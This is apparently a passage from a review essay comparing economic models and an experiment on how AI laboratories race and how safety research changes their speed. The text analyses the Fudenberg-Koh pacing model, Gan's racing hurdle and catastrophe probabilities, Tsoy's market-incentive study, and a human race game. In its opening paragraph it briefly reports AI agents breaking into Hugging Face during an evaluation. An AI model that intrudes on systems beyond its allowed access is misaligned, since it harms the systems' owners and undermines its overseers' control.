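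Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see a laboratory's internal models would shorten the lag before each firm learns that the other has started to race. This would make the evaluators useful even if they never found a dangerous model. But this version of Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that only deployed systems are dangerous. That assumption fits 2026 poorly, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

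The firms in the model also care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else.

### What a month of delay is worth

In his November paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University is less hopeful about competition. His model covers the period between an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, in proportions that stay fixed throughout.

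In the main scenario, racing laboratories use 50% of their computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. They finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan assumed the 50% share for capability research. The results show how the parts of the model interact and are not forecasts.

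Delay gives researchers more time to make each system safer, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems. Gan weighs the two by adding up the hazard over the whole period into a total, H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The value of a month is how much H falls when development takes one month longer. At 50% research, it is 0.083, or 8.3% a month in Gan's terms. One more month would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

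A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Gan calls this the racing hurdle. It has two parts:

- N × r is the cost of waiting. N is the number of laboratories and r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. A laboratory bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so the delay has to remove three times as much danger to be worth its while. With three laboratories this part is 0.75%.
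- κ × (N − 1) × π is the chance of losing a prize to a rival, such as leadership of the market. κ (kappa), here 0.075, is how much a head start helps: a lead of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here a half. This part is 7.5%.

The hurdle is thus about 8.3%, the same as the value of a month at 50% research, so the laboratories have no reason to slow down further. They would slow down much more under a common rule that set one research share for all of them to maximise their joint profits. One of them would win the prize in any case, and together they would bear all the danger, so they would keep slowing down until a month was worth only 0.25%. Research would fall to 0.06% of computing power, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

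The prize looks overwhelmingly important partly because of how Gan chose κ. He set it so that racing laboratories would choose the 50% research share he had assumed, so the prize had to make up whatever the other part of the hurdle did not. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle that fits a 50% share is only 1.7%. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no positive κ fits, because discounting and the shared danger would already push laboratories beyond 50%.

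### When more safety means faster research

Gan then makes every laboratory spend more on safety and lets each choose its research share again:

| Safety research | Capability research | Left for customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% |

The laboratories respond by racing harder, but the chance of catastrophe still falls. With 25% of their resources going to safety, they put everything else into capability research and would add more if they could. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 46%, judging by Gan's results for similar rates of safety learning. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the safety gain.

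The increase from 50% to 75% also affects the pace less than its size suggests. In the model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed of progress, and the supply of chips grows anyway. By Gan's formula, the extra research shortens the period from 18 months to about 16.

The amount deployed changes more, because customers lose all their computing power. This is the least realistic part of the result. In the model, a laboratory gains nothing it values from serving customers, so it loses nothing by taking their chips. A real laboratory would lose the income that pays for its next training run, so it would probably add less research than Gan calculates.

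A different kind of safety progress makes each month of safety research teach more. Gan calls the amount learned the safety yield. The months in this table again follow from his formula:

| Yield compared with the main scenario | Capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe if research stayed at 50% | Chance after laboratories respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 95% | 14.6 months | 85.7% | 89.1% |
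| the same | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 61.3% | 16.9 months | 63.0% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 times | 78.1% | 15.6 months | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| 2 times | 95% | 14.6 months | 31.6% | 44.0% |

When the yield rises above its level in the main scenario, laboratories speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. This risk compensation is always partial in Gan's calculations.

The first two rows show the opposite effect. If the yield rises from three quarters of its usual value to all of it, research falls from 95% to 50%, and the period lengthens by more than three months. Delay is most attractive at intermediate yields, close to where the main scenario lies. When the yield is low, laboratories learn too little from a month of delay to justify waiting, so they go as fast as they can. At high yields, they learn so much anyway that another month would remove little more danger.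 Whether better safety research speeds or slows the race in this model therefore depends on how productive that research already was, which nobody has measured for real laboratories.

### The Accord and the price of secrecy

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and finds that it would not slow the race, because each laboratory could still choose its own research share and would gain as much as before from going faster. The Accord could still reduce the danger if its audits led to more safety research or made that research more productive, within the limits the two tables suggest. With safety at 25%, a common rule on speed would lower the chance of catastrophe from 53.6% to 4.1%.

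One laboratory acting alone would also achieve fairly little. If it cut its research to 0.06%, its two rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%.

Gan's finding on the Accord follows almost directly from his model's assumption that laboratories cannot react to audit results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits could help sustain pacing, but only if competitors learned the results, which the Accord does not require.

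Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, so speed would no longer help a laboratory win the prize, and they would all slow down as much as under a common rule. In practice, publication is delayed, and foreign competitors can read the findings too. Still, the result gives more reason to worry that stronger security can speed up the race by making a lead last longer.

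### Where the disagreement comes from

The two models differ most in whether racing laboratories could go faster than they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing firms already go as fast as they can, so safety progress cannot speed them up and can only lead them to pace instead. In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories keep research at 50% when they could raise it to 95%, because they fear a catastrophe. If safety progress reduces that fear, they can speed up.

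The models also differ in whether competitors can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each knows that if it races, its rival may too, which can be enough to keep both pacing. Gan's laboratories choose a research share once and keep it. They can't reward a rival for slowing down or respond if it speeds up, so they are unlikely to hold back. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the result.

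The result also depends on how each model represents danger. Fudenberg and Koh draw a line between safe and dangerous capability. If the line moves faster, firms can earn more without crossing it, and pacing becomes more attractive. The safe side does not have to be perfectly safe, because adding the same small hazard on both sides of the line would leave the first cutoff where it was. But crossing the line has to clearly increase the danger. Gan's model has no such line. Safety knowledge reduces the danger proportionally, to about 36% of its former level after a year of research at the usual rate, so each further month of delay removes less danger than the last.

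Despite this, in both models, laboratories that coordinate go faster when safety improves. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms keep up with the threshold, and Gan's common rule raises research from 0.06% to 0.22% when the yield rises by a quarter. In both, better safety research can also slow laboratories that were racing at full speed. The models' results conflict only for laboratories that compete but hold back somewhat out of fear.

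The laboratories' conduct in 2026 gives some support to both models. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their plans within days or weeks and reacted to each other's disclosures, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Both also had computing power serving customers that they could have moved to research, which is closer to Gan's. Nobody has found a clear line between safe and dangerous systems. A laboratory's own threshold may act as one if the laboratory slows down when a model reaches it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but the laboratory can also change that threshold.

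Neither model has customers who reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at companies that build products on another firm's language model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because mistakes cost them money. The firm that supplies the model may invest too little, since others receive part of the benefit. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, and does not model a race to develop AI. Competition may therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice while weakening other kinds.

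### How people behave in a simulated race

Economic models assume that competitors calculate well. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how real people behaved in a simple race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

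In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they tied.

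Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback in which a winner would lose everything. Only winners faced this risk, which was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The prize gave players a strong reason to get slightly ahead. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and gets 59 points. One who plays Unsafe once wins and gets 110.4 points, with a 10% risk of losing them, for an average of about 99. Playing Unsafe in every round would average only about 12.

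Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People who faced the lower risk did not choose Unsafe noticeably more often, which is a small piece of evidence about risk compensation. It is limited because players may have thought both risks were high. The researchers later added a 10% group, who chose Unsafe more often, but from the second round on the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for other influences.

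The result in the title comes from a search through the data after these predictions had failed. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one full version of the analysis and 21% lower odds in the other. Only the first result was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.048, against 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates show slightly more Unsafe play with a larger lead.

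The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not show that one move caused the next. Still, they fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which competitors watch and respond to each other, better than Gan's, in which the choice is fixed.

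The experiment cannot settle how laboratories react to better safety research. The players were not executives, the risk threatened only the player who took it, and no group received a new safety method. The unsafe choice also brought faster progress and more money in the current round, so a player might have made it for either reason.

### Does racing leave time for safety research?

Both economic models assume that safety knowledge grows with time, whatever the laboratories do with capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue for something similar in *Against racing to AGI*. They think it is in nobody's interest for states to race to be first to build AGI (AI that matches the most competent people in every cognitive field), partly because racing harms safety research.

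If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have each generation of AI for half as long before a stronger one replaces it. They can do less safety work on that generation and with its help, so they know less when the next arrives. This happens at every level of capability, and the shortfall adds up. A race also tempts companies to move people and AI systems from safety to capability, which would make the shortfall worse.

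Racing can also make existing safety measures less useful. Many researchers work on tests that show whether a system is dangerous, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such a test does little good if the developer will go ahead whatever the result. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, were useful because the company was willing to shelve the model. A race makes it less likely that anyone will be able and willing to stop after a bad result.

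The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that safety research may depend on progress at the frontier. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because findings about weaker ones may not carry over, and they hope to use powerful systems as research assistants. If it does, slowing capability progress would also slow safety research.

How much racing reduces what researchers learn about safety in each generation depends on where that knowledge comes from. Suppose they learn ten useful things between one generation and the next, six because they had time and four because they had a new system to study. If the generations come twice as fast, they learn three things from the time and still four from the system, seven in all. They would still learn ten if all the knowledge came from having the new system, but only five if it all came from time.

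The answer also matters for Fudenberg and Koh's result, because their threshold keeps rising at the same rate while firms pause. If safety research depends heavily on new systems, g would fall whenever firms slowed down, and pacing would be harder to sustain than their model suggests. If racing instead takes researchers away from safety, g would fall when firms sped up, and a race already under way would be harder to stop.
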